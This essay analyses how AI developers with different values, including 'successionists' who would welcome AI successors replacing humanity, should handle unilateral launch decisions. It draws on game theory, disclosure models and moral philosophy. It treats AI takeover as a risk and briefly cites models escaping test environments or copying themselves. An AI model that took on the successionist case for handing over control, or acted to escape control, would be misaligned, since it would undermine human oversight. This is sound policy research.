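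Too much and too little were equally bad here, so λ was 1/2 and the best total for the group was the middle one, 6. But the two teams that preferred 10 gained 10 points for each unit that brought the total closer to their target and gave up only 4, so in theory they would push the total to 10. The average total was 9.8, and those two teams made 86% of the additions. All the teams together earned 82% of the most they could have.

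Everyone knew all the payoffs from the start and saw after each round what the others had done. The groups therefore resembled the second group of five developers, who have no evidence left to share. The total still ended up far above the best level. Abatayo and colleagues created the different goals by paying teams differently, so the experiment doesn't show how people act on moral convictions. Someone who believes AI successors would be very good may be less willing to compromise than a student playing for about 20 euros.

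In other sessions the teams could also remove units. Theory predicted a wasteful struggle, in which the teams that preferred 10 would add as much as they could and the teams that preferred 2 would remove as much as they could. The total would be 6, but the effort would reduce combined earnings to 67% of the maximum. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a similarly wasteful "tug-o-war" between agents who disagree.

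Actual earnings fell to 34% of what was possible. The total averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but it varied widely from round to round. It was zero or lower in about 23% of rounds, 15 or higher in about 16%, and exactly 6 in only 4.4%. These swings cost the groups 44% of the possible earnings, and the effort of pushing against one another cost 22%. Abatayo and colleagues think that teams with extreme preferences held back to avoid escalation, which made the total harder for everyone to predict. The swings shrank with practice but never disappeared.

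| Preferred total | Average points per round, adding only | Average points per round, adding and removing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

The teams that preferred 10 went from the highest earnings to the lowest when other teams gained the power to resist. A free driver who expects others to resist may therefore have a selfish reason to negotiate. Resisting was also expensive for the teams that preferred 2, which lost more than half of their earnings.

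Teams couldn't talk to one another in these sessions, and Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication would have helped. With only two teams, the swings cost just 8% of the possible earnings. A few AI developers who can talk to each other would probably do better than six teams that can't, but they would find it much harder to observe what the others were doing.

### What carries over from geoengineering to AI

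A dangerous AI launch, like geoengineering, would affect people who never agreed to it. The free-driver problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a launch can be harder to reverse. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the earth by about half a degree, and temperatures returned to normal after a year or two. Geoengineering would similarly wear off if the free driver stopped spraying, but a developer that publishes a powerful model can't get the copies back.

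It is less obvious what the "level" would be in AI, but the closest equivalent may be the date when a dangerous capability first appears. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity for similar, internationally coordinated pacing of the automation of AI research.

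If the level is a date, the launch happens on the earliest date that any capable developer prefers. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the developer that cared only about humanity's long-run survival would wait about 37 years. If the person-affecting developer can launch too, it would do so after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%.

Some decisions about AI look more like a yes-or-no choice. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) studied this type of choice in a game where groups of four could give up tokens to reduce a coming loss. If they didn't prevent the loss completely, any one member could deploy a free technology that would either save everyone's remaining tokens or destroy them all. Theory predicted that this option would reduce contributions or leave them unchanged. But people contributed more,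 except when the technology was very likely to work.

Cautious AI developers might respond in the same way, by putting more effort into safer ways of getting AI's benefits before a bolder rival launches. The evidence is limited because everyone in the game faced the same odds and nobody would have welcomed the bad outcome. Finding cures for disease by safer means would give a developer in a hurry to save lives less reason to launch, but it would not satisfy one that wanted AI successors.

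Cost is one of the biggest differences between the two technologies. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note that computing power, research funding and specialised talent are scarce, and that those who have them can keep them from others. Far fewer actors can build a frontier model than could spray particles, so the person with the most permissive values in the world probably can't build one.

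When few developers can act alone, there are fewer possible free drivers, but those few may still be more permissive than average. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take a step only because they judged it to be bad and never developed the means. Someone who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build would be unlikely to spend years raising money to build it, so the decision may be left to people who were unusually keen from the beginning.

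AI developers are also often rivals, whereas Weitzman's free driver wants a certain temperature and doesn't care who produces it. In the Bologna experiment, the two teams that preferred 10 shared the work, and split it exactly equally 37% of the time. When AI developers want to be ahead of one another, the speed each prefers depends on how fast the others are going, so they could end up moving faster than even the most permissive would have chosen alone. Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could encourage this kind of race.

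They also describe a free-rider problem in AI safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety work, but the whole world shares the benefit, so companies tend to do too little. AI therefore has both of the problems that Weitzman found in climate policy. People do too little of something costly that nearly everyone wants, and too much of something that a few want badly.

Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have learned to handle matters of global importance through long and tedious negotiations. Some of this restraint could apply to AI, since governments have power over the companies in their territory. But spraying particles would require flying a visible fleet of aircraft for years, while a company can train a model inside its own data centres, and other countries may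 not hear about it until the work is finished.

Weitzman thought a free-driver problem might be slightly easier to solve than a free-rider problem, because nobody has to argue about who will pay. A country that gives up geoengineering saves the cost of the aircraft. This advantage mostly disappears with AI, because the companies closest to a launch would lose large revenues by waiting and might demand something in return.

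## What a developer can learn from others whose values differ

Sharing evidence cannot stop launches that result from different values, but it can change what developers believe. A developer that learns it has underestimated a danger may hold back even if its values stay the same. But developers learn much of what they know about one another's evidence from what the others say and do, and values influence both.

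### Agreeing on a probability

Two people who start with the same beliefs can end up with different ones because they see different evidence. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

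*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann puts the probability at 70%. She would then put it at 70% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so the average probability across those situations is 70%. If it were also common knowledge that Ben puts it at 40%, the average across the same situations would be 40%, which is impossible because two people with the same prior must get the same average.

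To illustrate how people reach agreement, Aumann imagines a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ann tosses it once and gets heads, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Ben tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, each can infer the other's result from hearing their probability, and both move to 1/2.

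Ann and Ben take longer to agree if they don't know how much evidence the other has. Three heads and one tail would also have led Ann to say 2/3. If she had made those four tosses and Ben only his one, the right answer from all the evidence would be 4/7, or about 57%. Aumann's theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised numbers. Two labs would agree faster if they also told each other how many tests they had run.

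Aumann's theorem requires two people to trust each other's reports and their probabilities to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In one of Aumann's examples, one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and each knows what the other thinks, but they still disagree because one of them isn't sure that the other knows. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in the proof and shows that people can go on disagreeing if any one of them is relaxed. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both revise it by the standard rule of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that their evidence is true. Two labs may therefore still give different probabilities after a long and honest exchange even if both are rational and they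 agree about values.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that people's probabilities will match, but not their decisions. Suppose the cautious developer from the earlier example, with a risk threshold of 1%, and the tolerant one, with a threshold of 20%, exchange everything they know and agree that a system has a 10% risk of catastrophe. The cautious developer will still refuse to launch, and the tolerant one will go ahead. They will make the same choice only if the evidence moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 20%.

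The theorem also applies only to events that both people define in the same way, such as "humans lose control of the system within five years." It doesn't apply to "the launch turns out well," because a successionist and a cautious developer would count different outcomes as turning out well. Even if they knew each other's probabilities for it exactly, they would have no reason to bring them closer together.

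### Learning from other developers' restraint

A developer can see whether its rivals launch even if it can't see their evidence. In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed how jurors should vote when each has private evidence, and their reasoning also applies to the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose 15 developers have the same goals and can each take a step that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has run its own test, which is right 75% of the time, and wants to go ahead if the step is more than 50% likely to be good. A developer with a favourable result is 75% confident that the step is good, so it seems that the developer should act.

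But the developer's choice matters only if the other 14 all hold back, since otherwise someone else will take the step. If the others act whenever their own tests are favourable, then all 14 holding back means that all 14 had unfavourable results. With 14 unfavourable results and only one favourable one, the chance that the step is good is about 1 in 1.6 million, so the developer should hold back.

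The other developers can reason the same way. If they all decide never to act, their restraint is no longer evidence of what their tests showed, and a developer with a favourable result should trust it and go ahead. So neither "always act on a favourable result" nor "never act" is a stable rule for all developers to follow.

The stable rule lies between the two. Each developer with a favourable result acts about 15% of the time. A developer then holds back with probability 0.891 if the step is good and 0.964 if it is bad, so restraint by any one of them is only slight evidence against the step. A favourable test makes the odds 3 to 1 that the step is good, and restraint by 14 others brings them back to even:

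3 × (0.891/0.964)^14 ≈ 1

A developer is indifferent between acting and holding back at even odds. No company would decide on a launch by rolling dice, but it could get a similar effect by requiring stronger evidence, so that it acts only on the strongest favourable results. The higher bar that Bostrom and colleagues calculated for acting on an estimate works this way.

| Rule for 15 developers | A bad step goes ahead | Nobody takes a good step |
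|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a favourable test | 99% | Almost never |
| Everyone allows for the others' restraint | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning therefore prevents more than half of the bad launches, but a vote does far better. With thousands of developers, the 43% would barely change and the 99% would approach 100%.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this way in practice, and experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that they often don't. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 14 others had relied on the same flawed test, their restraint would be no more informative than restraint by one of them.

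Talking can be a better way for developers to learn from one another than drawing inferences from one another's choices. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely when the model allows communication or mistrials. Jurors have no reason to mislead one another if they would all want the same verdict after hearing all the evidence, but differences in how much proof they need may give them one.

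### When the other developers have different thresholds

How much a developer can learn from a rival's restraint depends on how much evidence of safety the rival would have needed to go ahead. Suppose again that a step is equally likely to be safe or catastrophic, and that a developer's own test, which is right 75% of the time, comes out favourable. A rival has run an equally good test of its own, but has neither launched nor explained why not. Assume the rival relies only on its own test, so it is either 75% or 25% confident that the step is safe, depending on the result.

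If the peer needs 50% confidence to act, it would have acted on a favourable result, so its silence means its result was unfavourable. The two tests then cancel out, and the developer should drop from 75% to 50%. But if the peer needs 90% confidence, it would have stayed silent either way, so the developer should stay at 75%, even if 14 such peers are silent. If the developer thinks the peer is equally likely to need 50% or 90%, it should end up at about 68%.

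A developer that needs 50% confidence in safety has a risk threshold p* of 50%, like the successionist in the earlier example, and one that needs 90% confidence has a p* of 10%. So restraint by a risk-tolerant developer is stronger evidence of danger than restraint by a cautious one.

The same is true when the evidence comes in more than two strengths. Suppose a developer estimates the risk from a system at 25%. A peer has all the same evidence and has also run one more test, with four equally likely results that would change the estimate to 0.5%, 5.5%, 30% or 64%. The developer sees what the peer decides but not the test result. The table shows what the developer should then believe about the risk.

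| Peer's risk threshold | Risk if the peer holds back | Risk if the peer launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (cautious) | 33% | 0.5% |
| 20% (tolerant) | 47% | 3% |
| 50% (successionist) | 64% | 12% |

The cautious peer would launch only after the best of the four results, so its launch would be much more informative than its restraint, which rules out only that result. The successionist would launch after three of the four, so its launch is weak reassurance.

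The developers most likely to launch learn the least from others' restraint. A second successionist with a threshold of 50% and an estimate of 25% would be willing to launch. It would raise its estimate to 33% if the cautious peer held back, or to 47% if the tolerant peer did, and would still launch in either case. Only restraint by an equally permissive developer would stop it. The most permissive developer has no such peer, and it expects everyone else to hold back in many cases where it would want to launch.

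The numbers in the table also apply only if the peer decided on the basis of risk alone. A developer may hold back because it lacks computing power or because its customers want something else. A successionist may hold back because it has learned that a system would not be conscious, which would lower its threshold, as in the earlier example. Other developers could then mistake its restraint for evidence that the risk of losing control is higher than they thought, even though it had learned nothing new about that risk.

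### Why reports become vague

A developer that tells its rivals what it has found has a reason to exaggerate if it wants to influence them, and rivals who know this will discount what it tells them.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this problem with an informed sender and a receiver who makes a decision that affects both. The sender's message is cheap talk, meaning that the receiver can't check it and sending it doesn't directly affect either party's payoff. They showed that the sender ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

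For example, suppose a cautious lab has found a flaw in a method that a rival also uses. If the rival knew everything the lab knows, it would delay its next launch by between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. On the same evidence, the cautious lab would want the rival to wait 5 days longer, and the rival knows this. Each side wants the delay to be as close as possible to the length it prefers, and a miss of 10 days is four times as bad as a miss of 5.

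The lab cannot credibly report an exact number. If the rival would believe it, the lab would report 35 days when the rival's ideal was 30. The rival, expecting this, would subtract 5, and the lab would then have a reason to add more. But three vague messages can work:

- "Short" means that the rival's ideal delay is below about 13 days, and the rival waits 7 days.
- "Medium" means between 13 and 47 days, and the rival waits 30.
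- "Long" means more than 47 days, and the rival waits 73.

Suppose the rival's ideal wait is 20 days, so the lab would like it to wait 25. If the lab says "medium", the rival waits 30 days, which is 5 too many for the lab, whereas "long" would make it wait 73, which is 48 too many. The lab therefore prefers to say "medium", which is the truth.

If the whole scale runs from 0 to 1, the lab's bias, b, is 0.05. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, gives the condition for N distinguishable messages:

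2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three can work. If b is 0.25 or more, even two messages cannot work, so the rival learns nothing.

| Extra delay the lab wants | Most messages that can work | Rival's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 6 days |
| 5 days | 3 | 13 days |
| 10 days | 2 | 18 days |
| 25 days or more | 1 (no information) | 29 days |

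The typical error is the square root of the rival's average squared error. It grows quickly as the labs' goals diverge, because a modest difference in goals can remove much of the information from a report. Even when a lab wants one extra day, its rival's typical error is 6 days.

This hurts the lab too. *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) shows that with these payoffs the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b², however many messages they use, so more precise reports help both equally. Rasmusen observes that when a receiver ignores a biased sender, both do worse than if the sender had to tell the truth.

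Real labs may do better than this because they deal with one another repeatedly and may care about their reputations or dislike lying. But developers' values can also differ by far more than 5% of the scale. A lab that wants a rival to wait 20 years and a rival that wants to wait 20 days could learn almost nothing from each other's unsupported statements about how long to wait.

Developers whose values differ might still be able to give each other credible comparisons of risks. According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, cheap talk along a single dimension is informative only if the sender's incentive to exaggerate is small enough. A cautious lab may want its rivals to worry more about every danger, but if it fears two dangers equally, it has no reason to lie about which one its tests found more likely.

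### Evidence that others can check

Sending the same reports through a go-between does little to solve the problem. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that randomly garbling some messages can improve communication, because the receiver then reacts less strongly to each message and the sender has less reason to distort the truth. With a bias of 10 days, a 1-in-126 chance of garbling cuts the rival's typical error from 17.6 days to 17.3. No go-between relying only on the lab's reports could do better, unless the rival let the go-between make the decision.

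*Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, models senders who each hold a different piece of related information. When they all report to one receiver, they reveal nothing, but when they report to several receivers, they can reveal everything. This gives labs some reason to publish their findings to the whole industry instead of warning one rival in private, though the result comes from a model, and labs differ in more ways than its senders do.

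Reports become much more useful when others can verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models introduced by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and may end up disclosing nearly everything. Suppose ten labs have tested their systems and found risks of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%. All of them want to look safe, and outsiders assume that each silent lab has the average risk of all the silent labs. If all ten stayed silent, outsiders would assume 5.5%, so the labs at 5% or below would publish. The average among the rest would then be 8%, so the labs at 6% and 7% would publish too. This continues until only the lab at 10% is left, with nothing to gain by publishing.

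This works even if outsiders don't trust any of the labs or share their values. But they need to know that the tests took place, since a lab could otherwise claim it never ran one. They also need to know which way each lab would like to mislead them, or they will find it hard to interpret a lab's silence. A lab that wants customers to trust its system will hide bad results, while one that wants stricter rules for everybody may hide good ones.

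Raw evidence can also be dangerous or commercially valuable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sometimes the disputed decision is whether to publish information. A lab that shows its rivals exactly how a model escaped a test environment may also teach them how to build a more capable model.

Outside evaluators can help with this, because they can examine the evidence and publish a result without passing on the details. But evaluators have values too. Suppose one lab would want a delay 30 days longer than its rival would on the same evidence. That difference is too large for cheap talk between them to convey anything. An evaluator whose values lay halfway between theirs would differ from each by only 15 days, which is close enough for two distinguishable messages, though both would still be very vague. An evaluator that one lab considered perfectly neutral would look heavily biased to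 the other.

An evaluator can make its results more useful to developers with different values by reporting measurements instead of recommendations. "The model copied itself to another computer in 3 of 200 trials" is useful both to a cautious developer and to a successionist, who would welcome AI replacing humanity, while "The model is not safe enough to release" combines a finding with the evaluator's risk threshold. The evaluator still has to choose which trials to run, so it helps if developers with different values agree on the tests before anyone knows the results.

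### Why deferring in action loses its appeal

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm of deferring in action. Actors who share goals should welcome it, because a majority vote rarely leads to a mistake and they all agree on what counts as a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a norm under which the tallest person able to take the step decides for everyone. They don't recommend it, but in their model it performs surprisingly well, because it replaces the most optimistic estimate with one that is as likely to be too low as too high. This result depends heavily on shared goals. If the tallest person were a successionist, the cautious developers would have no reason to expect a decision that was right on average by their standards.

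Voting has the same weakness for a developer in the minority. Suppose four cautious developers and one tolerant developer agree that a launch carries a 10% risk. They vote four to one against it, and the tolerant developer gives up an expected gain of 0.5B. It learns nothing from losing the vote, since it already knew that the others had lower thresholds. It also gains nothing from their promise to obey the result, because they would not have launched anyway. If similar votes came up every year, it would expect to be worse off under the voting norm every year.

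The tolerant developer might still support the norm if it feared a bolder developer. Suppose a successionist is ready to launch a system with a 40% chance of taking over. If the tolerant developer counts every takeover as a catastrophe, it expects to lose 1.0B from that launch (0.6B − 1.6B), so it would give up its own launch to prevent this one. The successionist's compliance matters most, but the successionist has the weakest reason to comply because there is no bolder developer for the norm to protect it from.

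Bostrom and colleagues write that their norms do not depend on any particular moral theory. For example, a rule consequentialist, who judges rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them, could accept a norm of deferring because it would prevent many harmful steps. The form of the argument is independent of moral theory, but a successionist developer and a cautious one could both be rule consequentialists and disagree about which steps are harmful. The successionist might reasonably conclude that general acceptance of the norm would delay its most valued outcome by centuries.

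Scientists have sometimes successfully deferred to one another in their actions. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists gave up some months of research, and most of them probably wanted much the same things from the research. A developer would give up far more by deferring if it expected the others to object permanently.

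### Deferring on the facts

A developer can reject the group's decision and still defer to its estimates. Suppose the tolerant developer puts the risk from a system at 6%, while four equally well-informed developers put it at 25%, 26%, 28% and 30%. If it has no reason to trust its own estimate more than theirs, it might adopt the average of all five, 23%. That exceeds its 20% threshold, so it should stop, even though its values have not changed. A successionist with a threshold of 50% could accept the same estimate and launch.

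Epistemic deference can also change the threshold. If medical researchers convinced the tolerant developer that the system would bring only half the expected benefits, the developer's stakes would rise from 4:1 to 8:1, and its threshold would fall from 20% to about 11%.

To defer in this way, a developer has to separate what others know from what they want. Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" summarizes the theoretical case* includes the argument that a person's opinion sums up all their information, which makes it valuable even to someone who can't see the evidence. But an opinion about whether to launch also sums up the person's values. If a developer with a threshold of 1% calls a system too dangerous, others learn only that it estimates the risk at above 1%. The same statement from a developer with a threshold of 50% is a much more serious warning, because it means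 the estimate is above 50%.

It is therefore better to ask other developers how likely a clearly defined event is, how large they expect the benefits to be, and how quickly further safety work would reduce the risk. Whether a developer should also treat the others' moral views as evidence is a separate question.

Wishful thinking can also distort a developer's choice of whom to defer to. A developer might reasonably give less weight to estimates from people with a strong interest in the answer, but it has such an interest too. A lab eager to launch could dismiss every worried rival as biased and claim to be deferring to the experts who remained. It could make this harder by announcing, before the tests begin, whose estimates it will use and how much weight it will give each.

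## Whether moral disagreement is itself a reason to defer

A successionist and a humanist (here, someone who thinks losing humanity would be terrible whatever replaced it) could agree on every measurable fact about an AI system and still disagree about launching it. If there is a fact about whether AI systems replacing humanity would be good, the two are estimating it differently and at least one is mistaken, although calling their disagreement a difference in values suggests that neither is. The unilateralist's curse then applies to their moral estimates too, because the developer most mistaken about what is good acts first.

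In the earlier group of five developers whose valuations of a step varied around −1, sharing evidence left the chance of a launch at 58%. But if the step has a true moral value of −1, that variation is moral error, and averaging the five moral views would reduce the chance to 1.3%.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths, and they give every developer the same answer about the step.
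2. Developers are about equally good at discovering such truths.
3. Their moral errors are independent of one another.
4. Each developer wants to do what is right, whatever that proves to be.
5. A developer who values the step more than the others do should therefore suspect that it has overrated the step morally, and hold back.

### Whether there are moral facts to estimate

Moral realism is the view that some moral truths do not depend on human practices or thinking. The encyclopedia entry *Moral Disagreement* describes an ancient argument that seems to count against it. Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks a thing is bad while another thinks it is good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

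Moral disagreement alone is weak evidence that there are no moral facts. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI run from 0% to 99.9%, and hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about the risk. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examined several more careful versions of the argument. He concluded that some clearly fail and that realists have no reason to think they can't meet the challenge raised by the others. This doesn't show that realism is true.

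A developer could also accept that there are moral facts and not care about them as such. It might care about conscious AI systems, or about its founders' grandchildren, without also wanting to do whatever is right. The philosopher Michael Smith called that further wish a fetish, because a good person cares about a friend directly. Lerner (2018) defends the wish, arguing that people can rationally choose to investigate what morality requires, and that the wish behind the investigation must then be rational too. A developer that hires ethicists to find out whether its systems deserve moral concern seems to have such a wish. A developer that has never wondered may not, and learning that it has probably misjudged what is good might not motivate it to change course.

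### Who counts as an equal judge

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. When they have disagreed before, they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks the first friend should regard the two answers as about equally likely, since the disagreement is evidence that someone has made a mistake and nothing suggests who.

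Another of Christensen's cases is closer to a launch decision. Two doctors have studied the same patient and the same research. One puts the probability of a diagnosis at 65% and the other at 35%, and the treatment for it is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't recommend the treatment based on the 65% estimate while admitting that the colleague's opinion is equally well supported. The patient would suffer the consequences of the doctor's confidence, as the public would suffer the consequences of a developer's.

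The philosopher Adam Elga supports this view with an argument about track records. Suppose someone always thinks they are 70% likely to be right when they disagree with an equally good judge. After 100 disagreements, they would conclude that they had been right about 70 times and were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers. That would be absurd, so they should have started at 50%.

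The argument for deferring applies only to people who already have reason to regard each other as equals. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, adopts Elga's definition, under which two people are equals on a question if each thinks they would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. She argues that people rarely have grounds to think this about someone who rejects their most basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad. To judge the other person fairly, they have to set aside the disputed reasoning, and when the dispute covers most of ethics, that leaves little basis for judging anyone's moral reliability.

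Ethics also lacks the ordinary tests of reliability. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, uses an example of two copy-editors whose magazine follows a strict style guide, so there is usually one correct way to edit an article. Forecasters can compare their predictions with events, but nobody can look up how often a developer has been right about what makes a future good.

Whether a successionist and a humanist are equals in moral judgment may therefore depend on how much else they agree about. Two developers might share nearly all their views about cruelty, honesty and rights, and differ only over whether a conscious AI's life could matter as much as a person's. Each would have good reason to take the other's judgment seriously. Vavova accepts that people may have to become agnostic about hard moral questions like this one, and thinks this is reasonable because the evidence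 is poor and bias is common. But if one developer thought killing eight billion people was a minor harm, the other would have little reason to trust its moral judgment at all. In *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, Björkholm (2025) describes disagreements in which every attempt at resolution uncovers another disagreement.

Humanists who dismiss successionists on these grounds also face a difficulty. *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* (2023) argues that people need others' agreement to justify their confidence in many moral beliefs, and that they can't count agreement for those beliefs without counting disagreement against them. A humanist who feels surer because most people dread extinction is already treating other people's moral views as evidence. But if those views are evidence, they count far more against the successionist, who is probably in a small minority.

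### Errors that developers share

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose half the variance in the five developers' moral errors comes from something they share, such as having read the same philosophers. If each developer followed its own view, at least one would take the bad step 41% of the time. Averaging their views would cut this to about 10%, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent.

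A bias in one direction would be worse. People with strong objections to advanced AI rarely build it, so those who do may, as a group, judge a launch too favourably on moral grounds. If a step's true moral value were −1 and developers overrated it by 1 on average, their views would centre on 0, and the average would favour the bad step half the time. A developer that takes moral disagreement seriously should therefore look beyond its rivals to people who were not selected for enthusiasm about AI.

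Outsiders can share errors too, and majorities have been badly wrong about morality. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the dissidents whose actions turned out well more easily than the others, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

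A successionist would probably lose such a vote, but could point out that early opponents of slavery would often have lost too. The comparison gives some support to protecting AI systems that might be conscious, but much less to an irreversible transfer of power, which such protection doesn't require.

### Taking moral views on trust

A developer that respects other people's moral judgment may still feel that it should make up its own mind. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody objects if this person trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer, but many people find it odd to accept on the friend's word alone that eating meat is wrong.

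In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath presents the apparent strangeness of deferring to others on moral questions as a problem for realists. If there are moral facts, it is hard to see why learning one from a reliable person should be any stranger than learning a fact of chemistry from a chemist. People who deny moral facts can easily explain the strangeness, because on their view there is no moral fact for the other person to know.

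Hills explains the oddity without denying that moral knowledge is possible. She thinks a good person needs moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain why an action is right and work out what to do in similar cases. Like riding a bicycle, this takes practice, and nobody can learn it just by being told the answer. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but in her view his action has no moral worth.

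She accepts that people should sometimes defer to others' moral judgment. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and would do better to trust the women who point it out. For a dangerous launch, this exception seems more important than the ideal of judging for oneself. Moral understanding might improve a developer's character, but whether the developer reached its decision unaided matters little to the people the launch could kill.

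*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead explains that taking a moral view on trust is suspicious because it usually means deferring to an equal, which is suspicious on any subject. The diner who calculated $43 would be wrong to either adopt the friend's $45 outright or ignore it. If this is correct, disagreement gives the successionist a reason to become less certain, but not to become a humanist.

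The successionist can also hold back without changing its mind. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare their norm of deferring in action to Joseph Raz's defence of legal authority. Raz holds that an authority is normally justified if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by judging each case themselves. A vote among developers could meet this condition if the same moral reasons applied to all of them. If the successionist's reasons were different, obeying the vote could lead it to follow them less well.

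### If values are partly one's own

Someone who denies that there are moral facts can treat "human extinction would be terrible" as expressing what a person cares about. On that view, the successionist and the humanist are not estimating the same thing. In an earlier example, four labs valued a step at −1 and a fifth valued it at +0.5, each correctly by its own standards, so their average of −0.7 is wrong by the standards of all five.

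Even if moral realism is true, what someone has reason to value could also depend partly on who they are. Many people think that two parents can both be right to want the last dose of a medicine for their own child. Perhaps a developer that regards its AI systems as its children has a reason to favour them that other people lack. The right answer would then differ between developers, and the curse would not return, because it arises only when everyone is estimating the same value.

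On these views, people can still be wrong about what they would care about if they knew more and thought harder, and a friend with similar values might notice the mistake first. But a successionist can learn about their own values from what a humanist would want after long reflection only if the two would end up with the same values. If their values would still differ, they have no common answer to find and can at most compromise.

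### A developer who is 70% confident

Many developers are probably unsure what to value. A developer might be 70% confident that AI successors would have full moral worth, so that a takeover would be at least as good as success under human control, and 30% confident that losing humanity would be among the worst possible outcomes.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about ordinary facts, provided the moral views are comparable. The developer multiplies the value each view gives an action by its confidence in that view, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

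Let success under human control be worth 1 and not launching be worth 0. A takeover is worth G if successors have full moral worth and −L if losing humanity is among the worst outcomes. If the probability of takeover is p, the developer should launch when

(1 − p) + p(0.7G − 0.3L) > 0

The highest acceptable probability of takeover then depends on G and L:

| Takeover if successors have full moral worth (G) | Takeover if losing humanity is among the worst outcomes (−L) | Highest acceptable probability of takeover |
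|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 67% |
| 1 | −99 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | −99 | No limit |
| 1,000 | −1,000,000 | About 1 in 300,000 |

The developer's confidence is the same in every row. Only the size of the stakes differs, and it is unclear how anyone could measure the stakes on one scale. A humanist can compare extinction with a single death, and a successionist can compare a galaxy of happy machines with a single happy life, but neither comparison shows how much a unit of value on one view is worth on the other.

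One method uses something that both views value equally, such as sparing one person a day of agony, as a common unit. The view that counts the most minds may then overwhelm the other. If successors could number in the trillions and each life counted as much as a human's, even 1% confidence in their moral worth might settle the decision. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling views that can't be compared directly so that each view's values have the same variance across the available options. This prevents a view from dominating just because its numbers are bigger. But if the only options are handing over control now and keeping it forever, both views end up with equal stakes. The developer then hands over control because it has 70% confidence in the view that favors doing so and 30% in the other. Its belief that losing humanity would be among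 the worst outcomes makes no difference, which seems hard to accept.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

The choice looks different if the developer can also keep humans in control for a century and let people decide then. Suppose people would know much more by then and would choose correctly 95% of the time, whichever view is right. For simplicity, suppose also that the correct outcome scores 100, the wrong one scores 0, and the delay itself causes no losses.

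| Option | Score if successors have full moral worth | Score if losing humanity is among the worst outcomes | Average at 70% and 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over control now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Keep human control forever | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Wait a century, then decide | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Waiting is clearly best here, and how the developer weighs the two views' stakes against each other matters much less than before. The developer should hand over control now only if it counts the first view's stakes as more than about 8 times the second's. It should keep human control forever only if it counts the second view's stakes as more than about 44 times the first's.

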